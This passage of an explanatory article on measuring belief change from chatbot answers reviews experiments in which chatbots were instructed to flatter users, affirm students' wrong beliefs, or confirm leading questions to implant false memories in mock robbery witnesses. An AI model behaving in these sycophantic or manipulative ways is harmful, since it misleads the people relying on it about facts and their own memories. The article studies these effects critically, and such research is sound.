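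Bean and colleagues also ran the test with a language model in place of people, instructing it to play the patient and consult the same chatbots. VentureBeat reports that these simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the real ones. A study that relied on them would have badly underestimated how often people fail to identify a relevant condition when using a chatbot.

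### Rating statements about politics

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs by asking people to rate their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In their main experiment, 1,147 people in the UK each researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine. Both groups rated the statements before and after their research. The researchers had prepared eight true and eight false statements for each topic, taking the true ones from reports by think tanks of differing political leanings.

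Each person researched two randomly chosen topics out of four and rated all four twice. The ratings of the two topics they didn't research show how much answers change when people are simply asked again, so each person serves as their own comparison group.

The score is built from the gap between ratings of true and false statements:

K = (growth of the gap on researched topics) − (growth of the gap on other topics)

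In the experiment, belief in true statements rose after research and belief in false ones fell. If research had merely made people more inclined to agree with everything, both ratings would have risen together and the gap between them would not have grown. On the logarithmic scale of the statistical model, K was 0.26 (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.32). The difference in K between chatbots and search engines was only 0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.13).

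Luettgau and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two methods are equally good. They had decided beforehand that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible, and they note that their interval encloses this range. But to establish equivalence, the interval would have to lie inside the range, and it is more than twice as wide. A difference of 0.13 would be half the effect of doing research. The experiment found no sign that chatbots inform people worse than search engines do, but it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

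An American study supports the same conclusion. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey asked about crime rates and vaccine safety in two nationally representative experiments. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

### What a fixed list leaves out

Closed probes are easy to score because every rating is already a number, and groups are easy to compare because everyone answers the same questions. But the results depend on the quality of the list of statements, and several of the political ones are questionable.

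One statement marked as true is that renewables provide 50 per cent of UK energy. They provide about half of the country's electricity, but a much smaller share of its energy, which includes fuel for heating and transport. A participant who learned this from a chatbot and lowered their rating would have been wrongly marked down. Another statement, marked as false, is that some scientists have claimed that lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates. Some researchers did claim this, so the statement is true even if their claim is wrong. A few flawed items among 64 are unlikely to have changed the overall result, but they would matter a great deal in a test with only five or six items.

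A more basic limitation is that the researchers chose the statements before anyone had talked to a chatbot. People asked whatever they liked about their topics, so a chatbot could have told someone a falsehood about immigration that none of the 16 immigration statements covered, and the ratings would not show whether that person believed it.

This also weakens a second experiment in the same paper, which had 1,711 participants and compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told to flatter the user or to argue for one side. The instructions made no detectable difference to belief in the true and false statements (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). But the persuasive version argued for opinions, such as that prison sentences should be harsher, and was told to use only accurate information. If it misled people, it probably did so by selecting facts, and the false impressions would depend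 on which facts it chose. Finding those impressions would have required an open question or probes written from the transcripts.

Guessing can also make a chatbot's effect look smaller than it is. If nobody knows whether a statement is true and everyone has to answer "true" or "false", about half will say "true". If a chatbot then convinces 20 per cent of its users that the statement is true and the rest keep guessing, about 60 per cent will say "true". The measured effect is ten percentage points, half the real one.

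People with no idea can choose the middle of a rating scale, but so can people who have thought about the question and find it evenly balanced. Researchers can also miscount neutral answers. Luettgau and colleagues divided the scale at 3.5 to count how many people had switched sides on a political opinion. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so a neutral answer would have counted as agreement.

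Chatbot users did worse than the comparison group on the open medical question but equally well on the closed political statements. The format may have contributed to this difference, since recognising a true statement is easier than recalling the name of an illness, but the subjects, tasks and kind of mistake that mattered also differed. A cleaner comparison would give everyone the same kind of conversation, then randomly assign half of them open questions and half closed ones.

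### When the outcome is credibility

The Penn State experiment on false health advice measured credibility rather than belief. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar divided participants into eight groups, combining two styles of chatbot (more or less conversational) with four verification conditions. Participants either had no way to check the answer, saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, had to click a verification button before continuing, or could click one if they wished. Checking the answer reduced the credibility of the information. McVerry reports that nearly half of those who had a choice checked the answer, and that the warning icon alone was not enough.

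Researchers have no baseline to subtract from a credibility rating, because people who haven't seen the chatbot's answer can't say how credible it was. Those people can still say how likely it is that ginger works better than chemotherapy.

The ratings also can't distinguish good judgement from general suspicion. Every participant received misinformation, so a lower credibility rating was always the better response. A verification button that made people doubt everything would have scored as well as one that helped them tell true from false. The researchers could have told the two apart if they had given some participants accurate advice and then asked everyone to rate true and false health claims. Among people who could choose whether to check, those who clicked may also have been more sceptical already.

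Whether people agree with the chatbot when it is wrong is an outcome closer to belief. Yazan (2026) found that a warm conversational style increased this agreement, even though people could check the answers with a web search. The agreement is about a particular question with a right answer, which people without the chatbot could also answer.

### From one misleading answer to a list of probes

Probes work best when open questions come first, to find out which mistakes readers make, and closed questions follow, to measure how common those mistakes are. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts a real case that shows how this could work. A 60-year-old man who wanted to avoid chloride read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace it, and he ate sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, with hallucinations and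 a bromide level more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. When Illingworth later asked four chatbots the man's question, none repeated the mistake, but their answers left out important information.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what can replace chloride, and it answers, "Bromide can replace chloride for many purposes. Sodium bromide is a white, salty-tasting crystal that dissolves in water, just as table salt does. Doctors prescribed it as a sedative for decades." Each sentence is true, but the first refers to purposes like disinfecting swimming pools, and people who eat sodium bromide regularly can poison themselves.

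The researchers first list what the answer states, sentence by sentence. Then they write down what a trusting reader would conclude from it, and especially what that reader might do. They need an expert, here a toxicologist, to identify what the answer omits, because people who don't know that bromide is poisonous won't notice that the warning is missing. It helps if two people make separate lists and compare them.

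The researchers next run a pilot with open questions. A question like "What would you tell a friend who wants to eat less salt?" shows what readers would do with the information, while "What did the answer say?" mostly tests memory. Some pilot participants should answer without reading the text, so that the researchers can see which mistakes people make anyway.

The pilot can be small. If one reader in ten makes a certain mistake in their answer, a pilot with 29 readers has a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once. For a mistake that one reader in 20 makes, the pilot needs 59 readers. Some people hold a false belief without mentioning it, so a cautious researcher would recruit more.

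The mistakes that recur become closed probes, as far as possible in the readers' own words. Each should contain a single claim, and it should be precise enough to have a definite answer, which the statement about UK energy was not. It should also be about the world rather than about what anyone has said, to avoid the problem with the statement about lockdowns. Suppose several pilot readers wrote that extra bromide "just passes through you". The final list might then look like this:

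| Origin of the probe | Statement to rate from 0 to 100 | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the answer | Doctors used to prescribe sodium bromide as a sedative. | True |
| Implied | Sodium bromide can replace table salt in food. | False |
| Inferred | Sodium bromide is safe to eat every day. | False |
| Found in the pilot | Any extra sodium bromide leaves the body within a day. | False |
| Omitted | Eating sodium bromide regularly can cause hallucinations. | True |
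| Foil | Sodium bromide smells of vinegar. | False |

New participants then rate the statements, some after reading the answer and some without it. The true statement about doctors shows whether readers took in the text. If they rate it no higher than non-readers do, a lack of false beliefs may only mean that they skimmed. If the ratings for replacing salt and for daily safety are higher among readers while the rating for vinegar is the same, the answer has misled people. If all three are higher, readers may have become more inclined to agree with anything about sodium bromide.

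The comparison group also matters because a question can itself give someone a false idea, as the experiment on witness interviews below shows. Researchers can avoid suggesting anything by having people name a belief of their own and rate it, as in the comparison of single messages with conversations below, but then each person rates a different statement.

The main test should still begin with one open-ended question, because thirty pilot readers will not make every mistake that a thousand participants make. Coders can put answers that match none of the listed statements in a separate category. If many of those answers contain the same mistake, the list was incomplete, and the researchers need to add a probe for that mistake and test it on new people.

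## How confident people are after wrong or flattering AI answers

True-or-false answers don't show how sure people are, so they miss the shift when a reader goes from thinking a claim very unlikely to thinking it close to 50% likely.

Suppose 100 people read a dry summary of the evidence for Brellin, and each person's confidence that it helps with sleep rises from 40 to 55. Another 100 read a personal story about it, and 18 of them go from 10 to 95 while the other 82 stay at 10.

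| | Dry summary | Personal story |
|---|---|---|
| Mean credence before | 40 | 10 |
| Mean credence after | 55 | 25.3 |
| Mean shift | +15 | +15.3 |
| Share above 50, before | 0% | 0% |
| Share above 50, after | 100% | 18% |
| Share above 90, after | 0% | 18% |

The two texts are about equally misleading when measured by mean shift. If everyone above 50 counts as a believer, the summary looks more than five times as bad as the story. If only people above 90 count, the summary looks harmless. Which measure is right depends on what people would do with the belief. Someone at 55 might try a cheap supplement, but would probably want to be much surer before giving up a prescribed sleeping tablet. Researchers who record credences can report all of these figures, and the experiments on conspiracy theories described below show how large and small shifts are spread among real people.

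### A chatbot that agrees with beginners

In an experiment on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, the result depended on whether the researchers used a graded score or a count. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each program had four planted mistakes. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a separate model's assessment of what the student seemed to have misunderstood. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs and never correct them.

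Before and after each chat, the students rated 12 statements about the program, such as "The training dataset has outliers." The slider ran from −100 (confident that it is false) through 0 (unsure) to 100 (confident that it is true). Six statements were true and six were false. The researchers reversed the sign for the false ones, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief, and calculated two scores:

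Graded score = mean of all ratings

Count = share of ratings above 0

A student who moves from −60 to −5 on a statement gains 55 points in the graded score, but the count doesn't change because the belief is still wrong. Moving from −1 to 1 adds two points to the graded score and counts as one corrected belief.

The graded score rose significantly only after the less sycophantic chatbot. In the main analysis, sycophancy lowered the final graded score by 21.6 points (standard error 6.7). Sycophancy had no significant effect on the count.

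Bo and colleagues also sorted each pair of ratings by whether the student's belief was wrong, neutral or correct before and after the chat. This gives nine possible combinations, with 288 pairs of ratings for each chatbot. The pattern differed between the chatbots (p = 0.005), mainly because more wrong beliefs became neutral or correct after chats with the less sycophantic one. The p-value is probably too small, because the test treats all 576 pairs as independent although they came from only 24 students. The earlier count ignores every change from wrong to neutral, which may be part of the reason it showed no effect.

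The analysis may also have missed a change in the count. Its standard errors are about as large as they would be if each student had rated one statement instead of 12. With standard errors that large, sycophancy would have had to change the odds of a correct belief about sevenfold for the effect to be statistically significant.

The graded result has limits too. The 21.6 points seem to apply to students who used chatbots less often, and in the same statistical model the effect for frequent users is only about 4 points. The less sycophantic chatbot also had unusual help from a model that listed each student's misunderstandings. That model had seen the solutions and a list of common wrong ideas, several of which were in the quiz. An ordinary chatbot that didn't flatter people would probably have corrected fewer misunderstandings.

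The students achieved 49 per cent of the possible improvement in the program with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 per cent with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable.

### Wrong answers about films

Confidence can rise even as accuracy falls. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details of films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* (white and red). Some participants also had answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these details wrong. Newer models answered several of the questions correctly, so the experiments measure how wrong answers affect people, not how often today's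 assistants give them.

Everyone could say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The table gives the share of questions where people did so when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: the same, with a confidence question | 17% | 1% |
| 3: the same, without the confidence question | 32% | 2% |
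| 4: recorded AI answers always shown | 35% | 1% |

Only experiment 2 measured confidence. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Without AI, their mean confidence was 29.6 and they answered 27.6 per cent of the questions correctly. With AI, their mean confidence was 75.9 and they answered only 10.0 per cent correctly. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this rise in confidence, which left people with little reason to check their wrong answers.

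The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 per cent, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent, and confidence rose from 30 to 76. These results come from different sets of experiments. The fall in "I don't know" answers comes from experiment 1b, the fall in accuracy from experiments 2 to 4 pooled, and the rise in confidence from experiment 2, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17 to 1 per cent.

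The 17 per cent figure may be low because of how it was measured. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess, so they dropped the question from experiment 3. In that experiment, 32 per cent of answers given without AI were "I don't know". Different people took part in the two experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The AI's recorded answers help explain the low accuracy. Two of the 18 would have counted as correct under the researchers' marking rules, because one said the turtle in the film *Momo* was green and another said the football team wore white. Someone who always copied the AI would therefore have scored about 11 per cent on average, close to the 10 per cent that people with AI scored. These people asked for the AI's answer on 5.4 of the six questions on average.

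These ratings measure people's confidence in their own answers, so a person without AI who guessed "blue" and a person who copied "yellow" from the AI were rating different claims. To measure how far the AI's false claim changed belief, researchers would have to ask both of them how likely it is that the team plays in yellow.

Wrong answers don't always make people more confident. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos, and for some of them a deceptive assistant replaced the helpful one without notice in the last round. Accuracy fell to around 20 per cent among those who had not watched the relevant part of the video, but confidence was fairly stable across all conditions. This may be because these participants could consult a video, whereas people answering the film questions without AI had to rely on memory.

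### Scoring confidence against the truth

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers they give with 70 per cent confidence are correct. In experiment 2, mean confidence exceeded the share of correct answers by 2 points without AI and by 66 points with it. The small gap without AI doesn't prove that people were well calibrated, because they may have been too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others.

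The Brier score avoids this problem by scoring each answer separately before averaging:

Brier score = mean of (q − y)²

Here q is the credence divided by 100, and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A person who says 50 every time gets 0.25.

The claim that Brellin helps with sleep is false, so y is 0. A reader at 40 scores 0.4² = 0.16, a reader at 55 scores 0.30, and a reader at 95 scores 0.90. The dry summary worsens the mean score from 0.16 to 0.30. The personal story worsens it from 0.01 to 0.17, almost entirely because of the 18 people it convinced.

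The people who had wrong AI answers about films must have had a mean Brier score of at least 0.66², or just over 0.43, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. They would have scored better by giving the same answers with a confidence of 50 every time.

When a question has several possible answers, one version of the score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so the worst score is 2. Bo and colleagues used it for a short entry quiz with four options per question. The students chose the right option about three times out of five, but they averaged 0.69, hardly better than the 0.75 they would have scored by giving each option a 25 per cent chance. Many of them must therefore have been very sure of wrong answers.

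The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting what they really think. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, derives this and contrasts it with a linear rule, under which the penalty is simply the distance from the truth. If someone thinks a statement is 70 per cent likely to be true, their expected penalties are:

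| Reported credence | Brier penalty | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier penalty is smallest at the honest answer of 70. The linear penalty is smallest at 100, so it rewards people for exaggerating.

Researchers still need a comparison group to find out how much of the error came from the AI. If every statement is false, people can get good Brier scores just by being suspicious of everything, and the credibility ratings in the Penn State experiment have the same problem.

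### Sliders, fifties and "don't know"

The starting position of the handle on a 0-to-100 slider can influence the answers. If the handle starts at 50, researchers can't tell whether a participant chose 50 or never touched the slider. If it starts at the person's earlier answer, as it did on the 1-to-5 scale in the headline experiment, leaving it there is the easiest response. Researchers can hide the handle until the participant clicks on the line, or have people type a number.

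Even people who choose 50 deliberately may mean either that the evidence is balanced or that they don't know, as with the midpoint of the political rating scale. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that people's reports drifted towards the middle of the scale even when they understood the task and the payment gave them no reason to do it. This clustering matters most when researchers sort ratings into categories. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, only a rating of exactly 0 counted as neutral, so an unsure student who answered one point to either side was classified as having a correct or a wrong belief.

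A "don't know" button separates people who have no idea whether a claim is true from those who think it equally likely to be true or false, but it can distort the comparison between readers and non-readers. Suppose that 40 of 100 non-readers choose "don't know" about a false claim and the other 60 give it a mean credence of 30. Among 100 comparable readers, 60 still give a mean of 30 after reading the AI's answer, but the 40 who would have chosen "don't know" now give a mean of 60. The readers' overall mean is 42, so the AI seems to have added 12 points. If the 40 undecided non-readers had instead given a mean of 50, the non-readers' overall mean would have been 38 and the effect only 4 points. AI answers nearly eliminated "I don't know" in the film experiments, which suggests that this distortion could easily happen. It is safer to get a number from everybody and then ask whether they were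 guessing.

How often people say "I don't know" also depends on what a wrong answer costs them. In some groups, Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a correct answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". Answering is then worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50 per cent sure. When a wrong answer costs nothing, even a wild guess is worthwhile. If two people are equally sure but face different penalties, one may therefore guess while the other says "I don't know".

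### Paying people to report what they think

Economists often pay participants according to a proper scoring rule, so that careless or dishonest answers cost them money. But people who dislike risk have a reason to report credences nearer 50, because their payment then depends less on whether the statement is true. To remove this motive, *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposes that a better score should raise the chance of winning a fixed prize, not the amount paid.

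Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on a question to which every participant knew the answer. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report that chance. The prize was $8, and everyone was told that honest reports gave the best chance of winning it. Some students also saw exactly how the rule worked:

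| Reported chance of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance if red is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70 instead of 80 lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but greatly raises it if the urn is blue. Reporting 50 guarantees a 75 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn's colour, and some students said they preferred that.

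Students who saw the payment details gave false reports 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for those who did not. When the true chance was not 50 per cent, 28 per cent of the reports from students who saw the details were too close to 50, compared with 6 per cent from the others. The researchers also repeated a well-known study of competition between men and women. Men appeared more overconfident than women when the payment details were hidden, but the gap disappeared when the details were shown.

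The same distortion could hide part of an AI's effect on belief. Suppose readers have a true credence of 80 and non-readers 20, and everyone reports a number one-third of the way from their true credence to 50. The reports will be 70 and 30, so a true effect of 60 points will be measured as 40.

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, got a different result from a new experiment. They had students answer alone and in pairs, and found few signs in the pairs' chat messages that students were misreporting their beliefs. When 12 of 20 balls in a jar were red, 97 per cent of the students who answered alone under the binarized rule correctly gave the chance of red as 60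 per cent, as did 92 per cent of those who saw no payment details. Even under a linear rule, which rewarded exaggeration, 90 per cent gave the honest answer.

Healy and Kagel suggest that the earlier students misreported partly because of the screen, where they clicked on a slider instead of typing a number and the true chance appeared in small print. The slider alone can't explain the effect, since the students who did not see the payment details also used it and made about half as many false reports. But the slider may have made the payment details more distracting. The questions also differed. The two easiest probability questions in the chat experiment had answers of 50 and 60, so a pull towards 50 could change those reports little or not at all, while Danz and colleagues found most of their false reports on questions with answers of 20, 30, 70 and 80.

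Healy and Kagel recommend a payment rule that uses a list of choices. In each row, the participant chooses between winning $8 if the statement is true and winning $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1 per cent in the first row to 100 per cent in the last. Someone with a credence of 60 per cent should bet on the statement until the stated chance passes 60 per cent. The researchers then pay out one row at random, so anyone who misstates their credence risks getting the option they like less. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining this in the instructions and keeping the details off the answer screen.

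Most tests of AI text take place online, where complicated payment rules seem to bring little benefit. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared the binarized rule and another complex method with simply asking people. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, participants found the complex methods harder and took longer, but their reports were no more accurate on average, and the binarized rule led to larger errors than simply asking. However, Healy and Kagel note that unpaid answers tend to be noisier and to include more default answers of 50. For an online test of AI text, a flat fee and a plain request for an honest number are reasonable, provided that the researchers check for untouched sliders and unexplained answers of 50.

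If researchers pay for accuracy, they should avoid paying people for how well they judge their own answers. A participant could write an obviously wrong answer, report zero confidence in it and earn a perfect Brier score. Having everyone rate a fixed set of statements avoids this loophole.

The timing of the offer also matters, because money can change how people use the AI. In experiment 2 on films, participants who stood to win or lose 10 cents per question asked the AI for help on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4, and answered 17 per cent correctly instead of 10 per cent. Researchers who want to know what ordinary users come to believe should therefore mention the payment only after people have read the AI's answer.

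## Misleading questions in simulated witness interviews

A question can suggest something false without stating it. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, used such questions to test whether a chatbot that asks them distorts memory more than a form does. The misleading questions alone doubled the number of false memories, and the chatbot's approving replies added almost as many again. The experiment also matters for belief tests in general, because their questions can also suggest something false. Even people who had no interview reported more false details when they retook the same memory test a week later.

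### A robbery and five false details

Two hundred people watched a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. One group had no interview, and another filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions. The other two groups answered the same questions in a chat with what they were told was an AI police chatbot. One chatbot followed a script and gave no feedback, while the other used GPT-4 to comment on people's answers.

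Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Another mentioned "the robber with the tattoo", although none of the robbers had one.

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to confirm answers that accepted a false detail and to challenge answers that did not. When one person said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. Another person wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the person later reported seeing a tattoo.

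After a short break, everyone answered 25 new questions, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). An answer above 4 about one of the five false details counted as a false memory. Subtracting 4 from that answer gave a confidence score from 1 to 3. A week later, 194 of the 200 people answered the same questions again.

| Interview | False memories (out of 5), same day | After a week | Mean confidence, same day | After a week |
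|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot with replies | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

Chan and colleagues sometimes write that the chatbot with replies misled 36.4 per cent of users. That figure is 1.82 divided by five, so it is a share of answers and doesn't show how many people had a false memory. It also includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. Without an interview, 10.8 per cent of answers were false memories, so the interview accounts for the other 25.6 percentage points.

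### What the questions did and what the replies added

People who filled in the form had 0.54 more false memories than people who had no interview. The misleading questions caused this difference, since the form gave no feedback. The chatbot with replies produced another 0.74. Both differences were statistically significant.

The difference of 0.74 false memories combines the effect of the replies with the effect of answering a supposed police chatbot instead of a form. The scripted chatbot separates the two effects. It produced 0.26 more false memories than the form, a difference that could easily be chance, and the replies added a further 0.48 (p = 0.04).

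A week later, the chatbot with replies still led to considerably more false memories than no interview, but it no longer differed significantly from the form, nor did the form from no interview. Chan and colleagues emphasise that the number of false memories stayed constant after the chatbot interview, and suggest that chatbots produce more stable false memories. But the number nearly doubled among people without an interview, so the difference between the two groups fell from 1.28 to 0.82, or by about a third.

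People who had no interview may have reported more false details the second time because they had forgotten more of the video and guessed. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* distinguishes spontaneous false memories, which arise without any prompting, from those that a suggestion induces. The first memory test might also have been a suggestion, because everyone answered questions about a car, a tattoo and a brown hoodie. One question was whether they had seen the robber "pulling out the knife", which assumes that there was a knife. The experiment had no group that took the test only after a week, which would have helped to separate forgetting from suggestion.

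The confidence scores are hard to interpret. Every false memory scores at least 1, but most of the averages are below 1, so they must include zeros for people who had no false memories. A group's average can therefore rise because more people have false memories, even if nobody is surer of them. The chatbot with replies did not produce significantly higher confidence than the form on either day.

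Like the headline experiment, this one used few stimuli, with five false details about a single video. The chatbot was also instructed to reinforce mistakes. The results show how such a chatbot can affect a witness's memory, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would do the same.

### Later experiments on questioning

Psychologists had known for decades that misleading questions can distort memory. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1974 experiment in which people watched films of car accidents. Some were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, while for others the question said "hit". People who got the "smashed" question gave higher speeds, and a week later they were more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although there was none. Elizabeth Loftus ran that experiment and also co-wrote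 the chatbot study, so her favourable summary of the chatbot results is not independent confirmation. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues repeated another of her early experiments online. In *The misinformation effect*, they call the effect robust but note that researchers still disagree about what causes it.

Later research suggests that a chatbot can question witnesses without doing this kind of harm if it avoids leading questions. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, had 90 people watch an event. Ten minutes later, a third answered plain questions from a chatbot, a third answered a human interviewer and a third were not questioned. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 38.2 for the group that had not been questioned. The two groups made about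 the same number of errors (6.6 and 6.0, respectively).

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT or untrained adults question 78 children about a video. ChatGPT elicited less false information in total, but only because it asked fewer questions. The amount of false information per question did not differ.

It is less clear whether telling a chatbot to avoid leading questions improves people's memory. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to write a witness statement with GPT-4. Some used the ordinary version and others used one instructed to ask open questions. Both groups later scored about 24.2 out of 50 on a memory test. Zhou and colleagues call the two versions equivalent, but with so few people, the true difference could be as large as 3.4 points in either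 direction. Everyone used GPT-4, so the study can't show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed memory compared with writing without it.

### How a probe can change a belief

Reactivity is a change in belief caused by measuring it. It can happen in several ways, which don't all shift the results in the same direction.

The wording of a probe can contain a presupposition, which a person accepts by answering at all. Someone who answers the question about the camera with either "yes" or "no" has accepted the question's assumption about the car. "How much sooner do people fall asleep with Brellin?" has the same fault, because it assumes that the supplement works.

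Even a question that doesn't presuppose the false claim repeats it. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have encountered it before, probably because familiar claims are easier to process. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes this illusory truth effect as robust and widely replicated.

*Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?* (Clifford and Sullivan, 2023) tested whether asking people about conspiracy theories makes them more likely to believe them. Over about a week, the researchers asked people about some theories once, others three times and others not at all, then asked about all of them in a final survey. When people had to agree or disagree with a theory, a single earlier question raised belief in it by 3.2 percentage points a week later, from a baseline of about 21 per cent. The researchers estimate that asking 1,000 people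 five such questions would create about 160 new conspiracy beliefs.

The evidence for this is mixed. Asking three times raised belief by 3.5 points, hardly more than asking once did, although the illusory truth effect usually grows with repetition. An earlier study by the same researchers found no increase. In an experiment described below, which compares single AI messages with conversations, rating a belief beforehand had little effect on later ratings. Clifford and Sullivan also note that the illusory truth effect is usually weaker when people judge a claim's accuracy the first time they see it, as they do in a belief test.

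Pretest sensitisation is the effect of a first rating on how people read the AI's answer. A reader who is already thinking about sleep may notice that the Brellin answer never mentions a comparison group. The pretest would then make the answer less misleading than it is for ordinary users. But it could instead draw attention to the eleven minutes and make the answer more misleading. Memory research has found both patterns. According to *Telling a good story*, recalling an event early can make witnesses either more or less open to misinformation they meet later.

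People may also want to stay consistent with what they said earlier. A reader who gave Brellin a credence of 20 may hesitate to say 60 ten minutes later, which would make the answer's effect look too small. In the robbery experiment, the same motive could have made the effect look too large. Someone who had told the police chatbot that there was a camera where the robbers left the car would have had to contradict themselves to say that there was no car. The wish to be consistent could also explain part of the stability after a week, if people remembered their first answers and repeated them.

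Demand effects occur when participants guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. If people rate a claim, read an AI text about it and then rate the claim again, the purpose is fairly obvious. Some will change their rating to be helpful, and others will refuse to change it to show that they can't be fooled. Chan and colleagues tried to prevent this with a cover story that the study was about how viewers respond to footage of a crime. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, added distractor questions and measured beliefs in several ways, but still could not establish whether people had lastingly changed their minds or had only gone along with the chatbot for the moment.

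### Neutral wording

The simplest remedy is to remove presuppositions and leading phrases. Sun and colleagues rank interview questions by how suggestive they are. Open prompts such as "Tell me what happened" are the safest, yes-or-no questions encourage witnesses to guess, and questions that introduce a detail the witness has not mentioned are the most dangerous. But as the medical experiment showed, we can't learn which claims people reject from open prompts alone.

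Clifford and Sullivan recommend making people choose between two explanations. For example, they asked whether Joe Biden was avoiding public appearances because he had dementia or because he wanted media coverage to focus on his policies. In this format, earlier questions did not significantly increase belief in the conspiracy theories. A similar question about Brellin could be, "Does Brellin help people fall asleep sooner, or does it work no better than a dummy pill?"

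The drawback of this format is that people also learn from the second explanation. After a single question in this format, the share who chose the conventional explanation a week later rose by 3.5 points. A researcher who used it before the exposure might therefore protect readers against the mistake the test should detect. The format also doesn't record how sure people are of their choice unless the researcher adds a second question about that.

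### Foils and an unexposed group

Even when questions are worded neutrally, the share of readers who accept a false claim can greatly overstate the effect of the AI's answer. Using both foils (false claims that the answer did not make) and a comparison group that did not see the answer gives a better estimate.

Suppose 200 people read the Brellin answer and then judge whether each of two statements is true. Another 200 people judge the same statements without reading anything. The apparent false-belief rate among the readers is 40 per cent, the share who accept "Brellin helps people fall asleep sooner".

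| Statement | Readers who accept it | Non-readers who accept it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brellin helps people fall asleep sooner (target) | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Brellin contains seaweed (foil) | 18% | 13% | 5 points |

A quarter of non-readers accept the target, perhaps because they assume that a supplement on sale must do something. The answer can therefore account for at most 15 of the 40 points, if the two groups are otherwise alike. But readers are also 5 points more likely to believe in the seaweed, which the chatbot never mentioned. Reading about Brellin seems to have made them readier to accept anything about it. If this readiness affects both statements equally, the answer's specific effect on the belief about sleep is:

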